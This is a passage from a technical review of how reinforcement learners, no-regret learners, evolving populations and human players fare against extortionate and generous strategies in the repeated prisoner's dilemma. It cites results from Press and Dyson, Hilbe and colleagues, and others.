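Now let Y remember X's last move, and let r be the amount by which X's cooperation raises the probability that Y cooperates in the next round. If X still cooperates with a constant probability x, its gradient in the endless game becomes

−(1 + y) + r(4 − x)

The new term is Y's responsiveness, r, multiplied by what Y's cooperation is worth to X. When both players cooperate half the time, the gradient is −1.5 + 3.5r, so X gains by cooperating more once r is above 0.43. Tit-for-tat has an r of 1. Two learners that begin by moving at random have an r of 0, which is why they start to drift towards defection even when both can remember earlier moves.

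In *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Usui and Ueda (2021) worked out which strategies learners with a one-round memory could settle on. In their model, the two players take turns learning the best reply to each other's current strategy. Usui and Ueda checked whether each of the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies is the best reply to itself after every possible last round. Only three pass over a range of values of the discount factor δ, rather than only at isolated ones. One of them is a memory-one form of grim trigger, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation.

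| Strategy | Condition | With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | With payoffs 6, 4, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | None | Any δ | Any δ |
| Grim trigger | δ > (T − R)/(T − P) | δ > 1/2 | δ > 2/5 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | δ > (T − R)/(R − P) | Impossible | δ > 2/3 |

The last row matters for everything that follows. A player who defects once against win-stay lose-shift gets T instead of R, then P instead of R while both defect, and then returns to mutual cooperation. With the conventional payoffs, the player gains 2 points now and loses 2 in the next round, so any discounting makes the defection worthwhile. Usui and Ueda's simulations used payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0. With those, the defection gains 2 points but then loses 3, so a patient learner avoids defecting.

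Tit-for-tat fails for a different reason. After a one-sided defection, two tit-for-tat players keep alternating between T and S. A patient player does better by cooperating unconditionally, which ends the alternation, so a learner facing tit-for-tat learns to always cooperate. The other player then learns to always defect, because that is the best reply to unconditional cooperation. The best reply to constant defection is also to always defect, so two rounds of learning replace tit-for-tat with mutual defection.

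The list of equilibria is longer for strategies that cooperate with probabilities between 0 and 1. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, memory-one players have four types of symmetric equilibrium, in which they both cooperate, both defect, alternate, or both use equalizers.

Grim trigger appears in the table as a cooperative outcome, but players who keep exploring rarely cooperate under it. Suppose each of two grim players makes the wrong move in 0.5% of rounds. Mutual cooperation then lasts about 100 rounds, and it resumes only when both players cooperate by accident in the same round, which takes 40,000 rounds on average. Both therefore cooperate only about 0.25% of the time. With the conventional payoffs, no strategy on the list would keep Q-learners cooperating if they continue to explore.

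### Which outcome Q-learners reach

In the first experiments, described in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1996), Sandholm and Crites trained several kinds of Q-learner. All of them learned to play optimally against tit-for-tat, but they had much more trouble against each other. Those that did best used longer histories, stored their estimates in tables rather than recurrent neural networks, and explored for longer.

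In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) suggest that Sandholm and Crites stopped too early and explored too little to see much cooperation. Barfuss and Meylahn studied a variant of Q-learning that values the next situation by the agent's usual behaviour there instead of by its best entry. The game they used most had T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2. This is a mild dilemma, since defecting against a cooperator gains half a point, while mutual defection gives each player one point less than mutual cooperation.

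They first calculated how exploration affects stability. If an agent picks a move at random with probability ε, win-stay lose-shift is stable only when

δ > [2(T − 1) + ε(1 − S − T)] / [2(1 − ε)²]

With the payoffs above, δ must exceed 0.5 when ε is close to zero, 0.60 when ε is 0.1, and 0.93 when ε is 0.3. When ε is above about 0.33, no discount factor is high enough. If the conventional payoffs are rescaled so that R is 1 and P is 0, T becomes 2 and S becomes −0.5. The threshold for δ is then at least 1 for every ε.

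A stable outcome is useful only if the agents can reach it. If both agents jump straight to the best reply at every update, at most 1.6% of the 256 possible pairs of starting strategies lead to win-stay lose-shift. Agents that take smaller steps reach it much more often. When Barfuss and Meylahn replaced random experience with exact averages and set δ to 0.99, up to 40–50% of random starting tables led to win-stay lose-shift if the learning rate α and the exploration rate ε were both below about 0.1. Outside that range, more than half of the starting tables led to permanent defection.

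When they put the randomness back, agents that updated their strategies after batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds reached win-stay lose-shift in over 80% of 1,000 runs. The share of runs in the other two equilibria, defection and grim trigger, rose at first and later fell. This suggests that chance variation dislodges agents from those two more easily than from win-stay lose-shift, but the researchers offer this as a hypothesis because they had no theory of the noisy process. Cooperation took around 100,000 rounds to develop with batches, and around a million when the agents updated after every round. A pair of agents that meet for a few hundred rounds would still be near the start.

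A learner can also go wrong because it has too little experience. In one of Usui and Ueda's simulations, a Q-learner with a δ of 0.2 faced a fixed grim-trigger player. Such an impatient agent should learn to defect, but it learned to cooperate after mutual cooperation. Its first defection ended cooperation for good, so it updated the entry for defecting after mutual cooperation only once, and that entry stayed far from its true value. When Usui and Ueda gave the grim player a 1% error rate, cooperation sometimes resumed, so the learner gained more experience and learned to defect.

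### A proof that Q-learners can reach cooperation

Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners can move from constant defection to win-stay lose-shift. Their agents play in self-play and share a single table. The proof also requires "optimistic" starting entries, meaning that the agent initially overestimates what some of its moves will earn. With payoffs of 6, 4, 1 and 0 and a δ of 0.9, these entries meet the conditions:

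| Last round | Entry for cooperating | Entry for defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 20 | 25 |
| Both cooperated | 30 | 35 |

Assume first that the agents never explore. After mutual defection, the entry for defecting is 25 and the entry for cooperating is 20, so both agents keep defecting at first and get 1 each round. Permanent defection is worth only 10, so the entry for defecting falls. Once it drops below 20, both agents cooperate after mutual defection.

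The agents have now reached mutual cooperation, where defecting still has the higher entry in their table, at 35 against 30 for cooperating. So they alternate, both cooperating in one round and both defecting in the next. Starting from mutual cooperation, this alternation is worth 24.2, so the entry for defecting falls too. Once it drops below 30, the agents also cooperate after mutual cooperation. From then on they get 4 in every round, and the entry for cooperating rises from 30 towards 40. Defecting still has the higher entry after a one-sided defection, so their strategy is now win-stay lose-shift.

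This proof has a peculiar feature. Two copies that share a table and never explore always make the same move, so neither ever receives the temptation payoff or the sucker's payoff. They are in effect a single agent choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and the dilemma never arises. A second theorem allows exploration. It states that if α and ε are small enough, the agents reach a cooperative policy with high probability in a time proportional to 1/α. The proof works by showing that exploratory moves will probably be too few to push the agents off the path just described. (It counts the alternating phase as cooperative too.)

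The simulations fit the theorems. With δ at 0.6, cooperation became more likely as α and ε shrank, and it disappeared when ε was 0.2. Agents with small neural networks instead of tables developed similarly. After 500 iterations against a random player, they learned to defect, and after several thousand more against themselves, they learned win-stay lose-shift.

Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the main limitation of their analysis. They cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn, in which the agents had separate tables, as evidence that cooperation usually emerges without self-play. These simulations support that claim for mild dilemmas and patient agents with the same settings. Neither group's result covers the conventional payoffs, because both rely on win-stay lose-shift being stable.

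### A learner against a fixed extortioner

A naive learner, Y, scores highest against a fixed extortioner, X, by cooperating fully, but it has to get there in small steps. Press and Dyson tested this with an extortion factor of 5. In ten runs, they varied the metric, which sets how easily each of Y's four probabilities can change, so that Y took a different path to a higher score each time. All ten runs, and a much larger number that they didn't plot, ended with X at 3.94 and Y at 1.59, the scores when Y cooperates fully.

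A player Y who always defects can gain on average by cooperating once with an extortioner X, even though X never cooperates after mutual defection. Y gets 0 instead of 1 in the round when it cooperates. X may then cooperate for a while, for an average of 3/7 of a round when the extortion factor χ is 5. Y has gone back to defecting by then and gets 5 instead of 1 while X cooperates, which adds 12/7 points on average and leaves Y 0.71 points better off overall. For any χ the net gain is 15/(4χ + 1), which is 1.15 points when χ is 3 and 0.37 when χ is 10. Because the gain shrinks as extortion gets harsher, a learner that has to estimate payoffs from noisy play could take a long time to detect it.

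Press and Dyson did not prove that Y's climb could never get stuck. Chen and Zinger later proved it for a subset of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose (2022) extended the proof to games with discounting. They define an adapting path as a sequence of strategies for Y in which each strategy earns more than the one before, and which ends only when Y can't improve further. X plays a zero-determinant strategy under which the two players' scores rise and fall together, a class that includes extortionate and generous strategies.

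On such a line, any change that raises Y's score also raises X's. Miyagawa and colleagues used this to find the direction of every possible improvement. Raising any of Y's four response probabilities never lowers Y's score. Cooperating more in the opening round sometimes lowers it at first, but stops doing so once those four probabilities have risen far enough. Every adapting path therefore ends with Y cooperating in all rounds, wherever it began.

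The theorem requires T + S to be greater than 2P, which means that players earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than by both defecting. The conventional payoffs meet this condition, with T + S = 5 and 2P = 2. If T + S is less than 2P, Y loses more by first trying cooperation than it gains from X's response, so a gradient learner that starts from full defection keeps defecting.

### When the extortioner also adapts

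These results assume that X never changes its strategy. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, instead fixed Y's strategy and let X choose the extortion factor χ that gives it the highest payoff. They call Y's strategy "unbending" if X's payoff falls steadily as χ rises and doesn't depend on φ, the other number that X can adjust. An extortioner that tries to maximize its own payoff then does best by lowering χ towards 1.

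In the simplest example, Y uses a generous strategy that makes its own shortfall from 3 twice as large as X's. Y's strategy confines the scores to one line and X's confines them to another, so the scores must be where the lines cross. When X demands a larger share, its line tilts and the crossing point moves down Y's line, lowering both scores.

| Extortion factor χ | X's score if Y always cooperates | X's score if Y is generous | Y's score if Y is generous |
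|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 2.11 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 2.05 | 1.11 |

X earns more by demanding more from an unconditional cooperator, but extortion can only lower X's score against the generous player. X still scores higher than Y in every row after the first, so an X trying to beat Y rather than maximize its own total would have no reason to demand less.

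All zero-determinant strategies with a baseline above the mutual-defection payoff are unbending in this sense. So are some strategies that always cooperate after mutual cooperation and always defect after defecting against a cooperator. One of these, found by automatic search, cooperates with probability 1 after mutual cooperation, 0.52 after cooperating against a defector, 0 after defecting against a cooperator and 0.12 after mutual defection. Against an extortioner with χ = 2, this strategy gets 1.5 and the extortioner gets 2, while two copies of the strategy get 3 each.

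With the conventional payoffs, win-stay lose-shift isn't unbending, because the extortioner's score against it rises from 2 towards 2.67 as χ rises. So when Q-learners cooperate, the strategy they reach rewards harsher extortion, at least in this game. The result is different if T + S is less than 2P. With payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −3, an extortioner with χ = 2 averages −0.45 against win-stay lose-shift, which averages −0.23. The extortioner still enforces its two-to-one ratio, but both players are losing, so it loses twice as much as its opponent.

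In *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (2023), Chen and Fu let X adjust more than χ. In their donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other player b, X can choose any probability of cooperating after Y cooperates and any probability after Y defects. If Y plays a zero-determinant strategy with a baseline above mutual defection, X always learns to reciprocate cooperation fully.

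The other unbending strategies are less reliable. If b/c is at least 1.618, the golden ratio, X's highest payoff always comes from reciprocating cooperation fully. Below that ratio, X sometimes does best by always defecting. Even above it, X may fail to find the best strategy. For example, when b = 4, c = 1 and Y cooperates with probabilities 1, 3/4, 0 and 5/16, X gets 3 by fully reciprocating cooperation and 2.22 by always defecting. But if X never cooperates after a defection and reciprocates cooperation with a probability below 1/7, small increases in that probability lower its payoff. A gradient learner adjusting only that probability would therefore lower it to zero and always defect.

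A more basic problem is that Y gets a lower payoff by holding to its strategy. When χ is 3, the generous player in the table gets 1.40, but it could get 1.91 by cooperating fully. A naive learner in Y's position would follow its gradient toward full cooperation instead of waiting for X to relent. Y will hold to the strategy only if someone fixes it in advance or if Y takes account of X's learning, as agents trained to shape their partners do.

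Chen and Fu also let both players adapt at different speeds. If Y does nearly all the adapting, the game approaches the one that Press and Dyson studied, and if X does, it approaches the one in which Y's resistance works. In both cases, the player who learns ends up accommodating the other. At intermediate speeds, the two players get into an arms race. Unbending players could still enforce fairness while learning quickly, as long as they stayed partly unbending.

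### Learners with no regret

No-regret learners have a stronger guarantee, which is that their average regret per round shrinks to zero however the other player behaves. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned over the whole game by playing its best single action in every round, with the other player's moves held fixed. Several standard algorithms are no-regret, including multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards actions in proportion to how well they would have done so far.

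In the prisoner's dilemma itself, this guarantee rules out cooperation. With the conventional payoffs, each cooperative move earns 1 or 2 points less than defecting would have earned against the same move by the other player. A learner's regret is therefore at least as large as the number of times it has cooperated, so a no-regret learner choosing between the two moves must cooperate in a vanishing share of rounds. It does this even against tit-for-tat, where it averages 1 and could have had 3. Ordinary regret ignores the fact that the other player would have behaved differently. (A stricter measure, policy regret, takes these reactions into account.)

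Such a learner is hard to exploit in the prisoner's dilemma because defecting is always its best move. In other games, a strategist who understands the learner can do very well. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) showed in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that, except in some degenerate games, a strategist can get at least about its Stackelberg payoff against any no-regret learner, and can sometimes get more against many common ones. The Stackelberg payoff is the most a player could get by committing openly to a fixed mix of moves and letting the other player choose the best reply. It is at least as high as the player's payoff in any Nash equilibrium.

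A small game shows how. The strategist chooses a row, the learner chooses a column, and the strategist's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The strategist gains points only when it plays bottom and the learner plays right. If it plays bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is middle, and the strategist loses 2 points every round. If it plays bottom half the time or less, its average payoff is at most 0. Its Stackelberg payoff is therefore 0.

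Now suppose the game lasts 2,000 rounds and the learner plays whichever column would have earned the most so far, as multiplicative weights roughly does. The strategist plays top for the first 1,000 rounds. The learner settles on left and builds up 100 points, while the total for middle falls to −1,000 and the total for right stays at 0. The strategist then switches to bottom. After 100 more rounds, the total for left has dropped to 0 and the learner moves to right. Middle is the best reply to bottom, but its total takes another 900 rounds to catch up with right's. The strategist gets 2 in each of those rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game.

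The learner ends with a total of 0. Its best single column would also have earned 0, so it has no regret, even though it could have earned a point in each of 900 rounds by playing middle.

Swap regret detects this mistake. For each action the learner played, it measures how much better another action would have done in those same rounds. In the example, replacing right with middle would have gained 900 points. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved that if a learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero, a strategist can't earn more than its Stackelberg payoff in the long run. Some algorithms have this property, but multiplicative weights and others that choose mainly by each action's cumulative record don't.

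Low swap regret need not protect a learner from extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It stops a strategist from earning more than it could by openly committing to a strategy, but extortion is itself such a commitment. Suppose a learner treats whole memory-one strategies as its actions and tries each for long enough to measure its average payoff. Against a fixed extortioner with a factor of 5, its best action is full cooperation, which earns it 1.59 per round. A learner with no swap regret would therefore learn to cooperate, and the extortioner would earn 3.94 per round.

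## Extortion tested in evolving populations and on people

An extortioner facing a single naive learner can expect the learner to end up cooperating fully. In a population, though, players tend to copy strategies that score well, so a successful extortioner soon meets other extortioners. Human opponents may also resent the unequal split and refuse to cooperate, even when refusing costs them money. Researchers have studied extortion in populations mostly with simulations, and people's responses to it by having students play for cash.

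### How strategies compete in a population

A population simulation begins with a group of players who each have a fixed strategy. They meet in pairs for long repeated games, and each player's score is its average payoff. The program then picks two players at random, and one copies the other's strategy with a probability that rises with the other's lead in score. Occasionally, a player instead switches to a random strategy, representing a mutation. After many thousands of steps, the researcher counts how common each strategy has been. Biologists interpret the copying as reproduction, and economists as imitation. In a very large population, chance matters so little that the "replicator equation" can replace the simulation. In this equation, a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its average payoff exceeds the population's average.

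A common strategy mostly meets itself, so its success depends heavily on its payoff against itself. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a rare newcomer can't displace it. Newcomers must earn less against residents than residents earn against each other. If those payoffs are equal, newcomers must earn less against each other than residents earn against newcomers.

In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, Adami and Hintze (2012) applied this test to the equalizer (0.99, 0.97, 0.02, 0.01), which holds its opponent's payoff at 2. The table gives the row strategy's average score under the conventional payoffs.

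| | Against the equalizer | Against win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Equalizer** | 2 | 2.45 |
| **Win-stay lose-shift** | 2 | 3 |

The equalizer outscores win-stay lose-shift by 2.45 points to 2 when they meet, but averages less in a population made up of the two strategies. It holds every opponent to 2 points, including other equalizers, while two win-stay lose-shift players score 3 each against one another. If equalizers make up a share z of the population, they average 2z + 2.45(1 − z), and win-stay lose-shift players average 2z + 3(1 − z), which is higher for every z below 1.

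Adami and Hintze checked this by simulating 1,024 agents. Each agent played about 500 moves against an opponent before the program replaced one of them. Equalizers declined toward extinction whether they began as 40% or 60% of the population. Players who always defect also displace equalizers, because they score 1 against each other while an equalizer scores only 0.75 against them.

Equalizers can displace cooperators that punish too little. One very forgiving strategy, which cooperates 42% of the time after mutual defection, earns 2.11 against itself, slightly less than the 2.125 the equalizer earns against it. But when Adami and Hintze allowed mutations, populations that began with only equalizers evolved into this forgiving strategy. An equalizer's four probabilities must satisfy exact equations, so a random change to any one of them almost always destroys its control over the opponent's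 payoff.

Extortioners have a more serious problem than equalizers because they hold each other to a payoff of 1 per round. Even an unconditional cooperator can invade them. Against extortioners with an extortion factor of 3, for example, it earns 1.91 per round.

One remedy is for the controlling players to recognise each other by a tag and cooperate among themselves. Adami and Hintze calculated that tagged equalizers displace unconditional defectors if the equalizers make up more than 20% of the population at the start. If the defectors can also recognise and cooperate with each other, the equalizers must start above 69%. Other players that copied the equalizers' tag would undermine the arrangement.

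### Extortion as a step towards cooperation

Although extortioners don't last, they can help cooperation replace defection. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) simulated this in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, using a donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, so two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 0. Their extortioner had an extortion factor of 2.

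| | Against always defect | Against the extortioner | Against win-stay lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| **Extortioner** | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |
| **Win-stay lose-shift** | −0.5 | 0.42 | 2 |

A lone win-stay lose-shift player among defectors loses half a point per round, so a population of defectors can last a long time. Extortioners score the same as defectors in such a population and can therefore become common by luck. A lone win-stay lose-shift player then earns 0.42 from each extortioner, while the extortioners earn nothing from each other, so its strategy spreads. When the simulation included only defectors and win-stay lose-shift players, defection was the usual outcome at every population size. Adding either extortioners or tit-for-tat players let win-stay lose-shift prevail in large enough populations. Extortion was never the most common strategy.

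Population size matters because a lone newcomer plays only extortioners, while each extortioner has only one opponent who isn't an extortioner. In a population of M players with an extortion factor of χ, the newcomer collects a payoff x from each of the M − 1 extortioners. Each extortioner collects χx from the newcomer and nothing from the other extortioners, so the newcomer is ahead when M − 1 is greater than χ. In a population of two, which is the case Press and Dyson analysed, the extortioner is always ahead. When Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund let mutants use any memory-one strategy, selection favoured extortion only in populations of up to about ten.

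Extortion does much better if extortioners never meet each other, as when they belong to one species and their partners to another. But an extortioner whose partners have all learned to cooperate could still earn more by always defecting. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated 80 hosts, each with 25 symbionts, all of which cooperated at the start. When both species evolved at the same rate, both ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved 500 times as fast, they gained at first by defecting, but the hosts eventually became extortioners and took more than 90% of the surplus.

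Biologists call this advantage of the slower side the Red King effect. It agrees with Chen and Fu's finding that the player who adapts faster ends up accommodating the other. But the evidence for the 90% figure is thin, because it comes from a typical run with one set of parameters.

### Generous strategies and why they resist invasion

A generous strategy reverses the extortioner's bargain. It makes the player's own shortfall from the mutual-cooperation payoff a multiple χ of the opponent's shortfall:

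R − s_X = χ(R − s_Y), with χ above 1

With the conventional payoffs, one strategy that enforces this line is

p = (1, (χ − 1)/(3χ + 2), 1, 2(χ − 1)/(3χ + 2))

The generous zero-determinant strategy always cooperates after mutual cooperation and after exploiting the opponent. It usually punishes a defection but sometimes forgives it. When χ is 1.5, it cooperates with probability 1/13 after being exploited and 2/13 after mutual defection. Setting χ to 1 gives tit-for-tat.

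In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) proved that some generous strategies resist every possible mutant when payoffs only weakly influence copying, even though a generous player never outscores its opponent in the long run. A strategy resists a mutant if the mutant's chance of taking over a population of N players is at most 1/N, the chance for a mutant that copying neither favours nor opposes. (Their χ is the inverse of the one used here.)

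In a large population, this test compares what mutants and residents would earn if mutants made up a third of the players. If a mutant falls short of 3 by d against a generous resident, the resident falls short by χd. Mutants meet residents two thirds of the time and get at most 3 from each other, so their average shortfall is at least 2d/3. Residents meet mutants one third of the time and get exactly 3 from each other, so their average shortfall is χd/3. Residents therefore earn at least as much as mutants if χ is at most 2.

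The hardest mutant to resist is one that defects against residents but cooperates with its own kind. It shows why too much generosity fails.

| | χ = 1.5 | χ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutant's payoff against a resident | 1.57 | 2.23 |
| Resident's payoff against a mutant | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Mutants' average when they are a third of the population | 2.05 | 2.49 |
| Residents' average at that point | 2.29 | 2.23 |

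The mutant outscores the resident in both columns when they meet, but its share of the population grows only when χ is 3. For a population of N players, the exact limit on χ is (2N − 1)/(N + 1), or 1.97 when N is 100. A longer memory doesn't help the mutant, because two players can't average more than 3 points each, however much they remember.

The proof leaves one way to invade a generous population. An unconditional cooperator gets 3 there, the same as the residents, so it can spread by luck. Defectors can then exploit the cooperators, so the generous population's resistance doesn't guarantee that it will last.

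In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, populations of 100 players limited to zero-determinant strategies began with extortion and evolved towards generosity. When any memory-one strategy could appear, the populations spent more than 100 times as long near the resistant generous strategies as chance would predict. Win-stay lose-shift also did well, but it isn't resistant in the same sense, because Stewart and Plotkin found a strategy that selection favours over it. They disagree with Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund about which cooperative strategy does best, but both groups found that extortion fails in all but the smallest populations.

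### What "dominate" can mean

According to the title of Press and Dyson's paper, the repeated prisoner's dilemma contains strategies that "dominate any evolutionary opponent". Some commentators took this to mean that selfishness had overturned the success of tit-for-tat. The mathematician Mike Shulman disagreed in a 2012 blog post, *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Shulman called the discovery astounding but objected that beating each opponent is different from scoring well. Tit-for-tat never outscores the player it faces, but it did well in Axelrod's tournaments because both players scored highly in many of its matches. An extortioner tends to win matches in which both players score low.

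The word "dominate" fits extortion in some senses, but extortion is not a dominant strategy in the game-theoretic sense, which means doing at least as well as any alternative against every opponent. An extortioner averages 1 against tit-for-tat, while a cooperator could average 3.

A weaker meaning is that the player never scores below its opponent. Extortioners meet this definition in the long run, but that isn't a new finding, since a player who always defects meets it too. Equalizers don't meet it, because they score less than an opponent who always defects.

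The title is most defensible if "evolutionary opponent" means one naive learner who can't leave and whose partner never changes strategy. Against such an opponent, an extortioner eventually gets more than it could from mutual cooperation, so it gains in points as well as in rank. In an evolving population, the same strategy loses this advantage because players copy one another's strategies, which changes who meets whom.

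### Extortion in tournaments

Stewart and Plotkin also tested Shulman's distinction in a 2012 tournament of 19 strategies. An extortioner with a factor of 2 came second in matches won and second to last in total points. Constant defection won the most matches and scored the fewest points. According to Shulman, a generous strategy with the same factor scored about one percentage point more than generous tit-for-tat, which forgives some defections. Generous tit-for-tat scored about five points more than ordinary tit-for-tat.

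*Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) found similar results in a much larger tournament of 204 strategies.

| Strategy | Rank by score | Average score | Matches won | Rounds of mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best machine-trained strategy | 1 | 2.94 | 23% | 9% |
| Generous, factor 2 | 31 | 2.72 | 0% | 8% |
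| Tit-for-tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% | 16% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 88 | 2.62 | 10% | 12% |
| Extortionate, factor 2 | 200 | 1.82 | 85% | 65% |
| Always defect | 203 | 1.81 | 93% | 80% |

Knight and colleagues also tested whether strategies not designed as extortioners behaved like them. They recorded how often each strategy cooperated with each opponent after each of the four outcomes. They then found the closest set of four cooperation probabilities that enforces a linear relation between the players' payoffs, with the line passing through the mutual-defection payoffs, and calculated the squared distance to it. A small distance and an estimated extortion factor above 1 indicate extortion.

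The method needs long matches. In a 20-round example, an extortioner with true cooperation probabilities of 8/9, 1/2, 1/3 and 0 appeared to have probabilities of 1, 1/5, 3/8 and 0. A player who suspects extortion after a few dozen rounds could easily be wrong. To check the method, Knight and colleagues reproduced a tournament with 2,000 rounds per match and ran it 60 times.

Harper and colleagues had found the highest-scoring strategies in earlier work, using automatic search. They included lookup tables, small neural networks and machines with hidden internal states. According to Knight and colleagues, these strategies cooperate with one another but behave much like extortioners towards some weaker opponents. They treat different opponents differently without needing a tag, as Adami and Hintze had suggested a longer memory might allow. In a replicator simulation that began with equal shares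 of nearly all the strategies, the two highest scorers also ended with the largest shares.

This is good evidence that extorting everyone scores poorly against varied opponents. It is weaker evidence that the trained strategies are good in general, since Harper and colleagues trained them for very similar tournaments.

### Evolution of the learning rule

In the simulations above, each player keeps a fixed strategy until it copies another player's. In *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026) let the learning rule itself evolve. Their learners differ in how sensitive they are to payoffs. A highly sensitive learner nearly always switches to whatever gives a higher payoff, while an insensitive one switches almost at random.

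Couto and colleagues found that in most prisoner's dilemmas, sensitivity rises without limit and payoffs fall. The donation game that Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund used illustrates how this can happen. If a learner with sensitivity β and no memory of earlier rounds cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^β), it cooperates half the time when β = 0 and 12% of the time when β = 2.

| | Partner has β = 0 | Partner has β = 2 |
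|---|---|---|
| **Learner has β = 0** | 1 | −0.14 |
| **Learner has β = 2** | 1.38 | 0.24 |

The more sensitive learner earns more against either type of partner, but two sensitive learners earn less than two insensitive ones, so the choice between learning rules is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Selection for learners that respond better to their own rewards can therefore make all of them worse off.

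The result is different in snowdrift games, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. Some noise can then be an advantage, which Couto and colleagues compare to the Red King effect. They mostly study players who choose between single moves, and treat the repeated prisoner's dilemma only briefly, as a choice between tit-for-tat and constant defection. They haven't yet shown which learning rules would evolve among players who can use any memory-one strategy.

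### People against extortionate programs

Simulated players accept an unequal split if doing so raises their own payoff. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) tested whether people do the same. In the experiment, 60 first-year biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds against a computer program. The game used the conventional payoffs in units of 10 cents, so mutual cooperation paid each player €0.30 per round. The students didn't know how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program.

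Each student faced one of four programs, either extortionate or generous, with a factor of 3 or 1.5. As the theory predicts, the extortioners earned more than their partners and the generous programs earned less than theirs. But the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortioners overall, averaging 23.7 cents (factor 3) and 23.5 cents (factor 1.5) per round, compared with 19.2 and 20.8 cents. They earned more because students cooperated with them in 67.7% of rounds and with the extortioners in only 34.2%.

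The gap in cooperation widened during the game. With generous programs, cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. With extortioners it rose only from 30% to 40%, a change that could easily be due to chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, compared with one student in 30 facing a generous program.

The monetary incentive to cooperate doesn't explain this difference. With a factor of 3, a student would earn about 9 cents more per round by always cooperating than by always defecting when playing the extortioner, and about 8 cents more when playing the generous program. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski interpret the low cooperation as costly punishment. Among students facing the harsher extortioner, a cooperation rate 10 percentage points lower was associated with a loss per round of 2.9 cents for the program and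 1.1 cents for the student. In a questionnaire, more than half of the participants said equality had influenced their decisions.

Some students may not have discovered that cooperation paid. The extortioner opens with a defection and never cooperates after mutual defection, so a student must cooperate first, giving up 10 cents in that round, to see any response. The harsher extortioner then cooperates only 54% of the time. The more generous program cooperates in the first round and in 36% of the rounds that follow mutual defection. Two programs can therefore reward cooperation equally but differ in how easily students discover the reward.

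Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, distinguished between some of these explanations. They ran the two factor-3 programs again with 256 students at Zhejiang University in China, 32 in each of eight conditions. The games lasted at least 60 or at least 500 rounds. Half the students knew they were playing a fixed computer program, while the others heard only that they had a fixed opponent.

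| Rounds | Students knew about the program | Program with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | Yes | Extortionate |
| 500 | No | Generous |
| 60 | Yes | No significant difference |
| 60 | No | Generous |

In the long games with informed students, the extortioner averaged 2.94 points per round and the generous program 2.26. Students cooperated at similar rates with the extortioner (68%) and the generous program (65%). Cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. In equally long games with uninformed students, it fell over time, so experience alone didn't make people accept extortion.

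These results support Press and Dyson's prediction about a learner facing a fixed extortioner, but the extortioner's gain was modest. Its average score over the whole game was slightly below the 3 points per round that steady mutual cooperation would have earned, and it rose to 3.13 only in the last 60 rounds. Wang and colleagues' suggestion that extortion would have an evolutionary advantage doesn't follow from these results, because their extortioners never played each other.

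Knowing that they were playing a program could have mattered to the students for two reasons. People may care less about fairness when a machine gets the larger share. They may also refuse an unfair split to make the other player relent, which Press and Dyson argued is pointless against a player that can't change. Telling students about the program introduced both reasons at once. A comparison with a human opponent publicly committed to a fixed strategy would separate them, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would treat such an opponent like a computer.

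### People extorting each other

In those experiments, a program did the extorting. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) tested whether people would extort each other. It paired 102 biology students in Kiel for 49 rounds with the same payoffs, in cents. In some pairs, one player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10% more than the other. In others, either player could win it, and the remaining pairs had no bonus.

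| Who could win the bonus | Pairs | Cooperation | Rounds of mutual defection | Earnings per round, without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 15 | 55% | 24% | 23.1 cents |
| One player | 18 | 35% | 46% | 18.9 cents |
| Either player | 18 | 35% | 45% | 19.0 cents |

When only one player in a pair was eligible for the bonus, 10 of the 18 eligible players won it. Players who behaved like extortioners earned less from the game itself than generous players did in pairs without a bonus, and earned more only once the bonus was added. Their partners often defected in protest, but this didn't make the extortioners more cooperative in the last 19 rounds.

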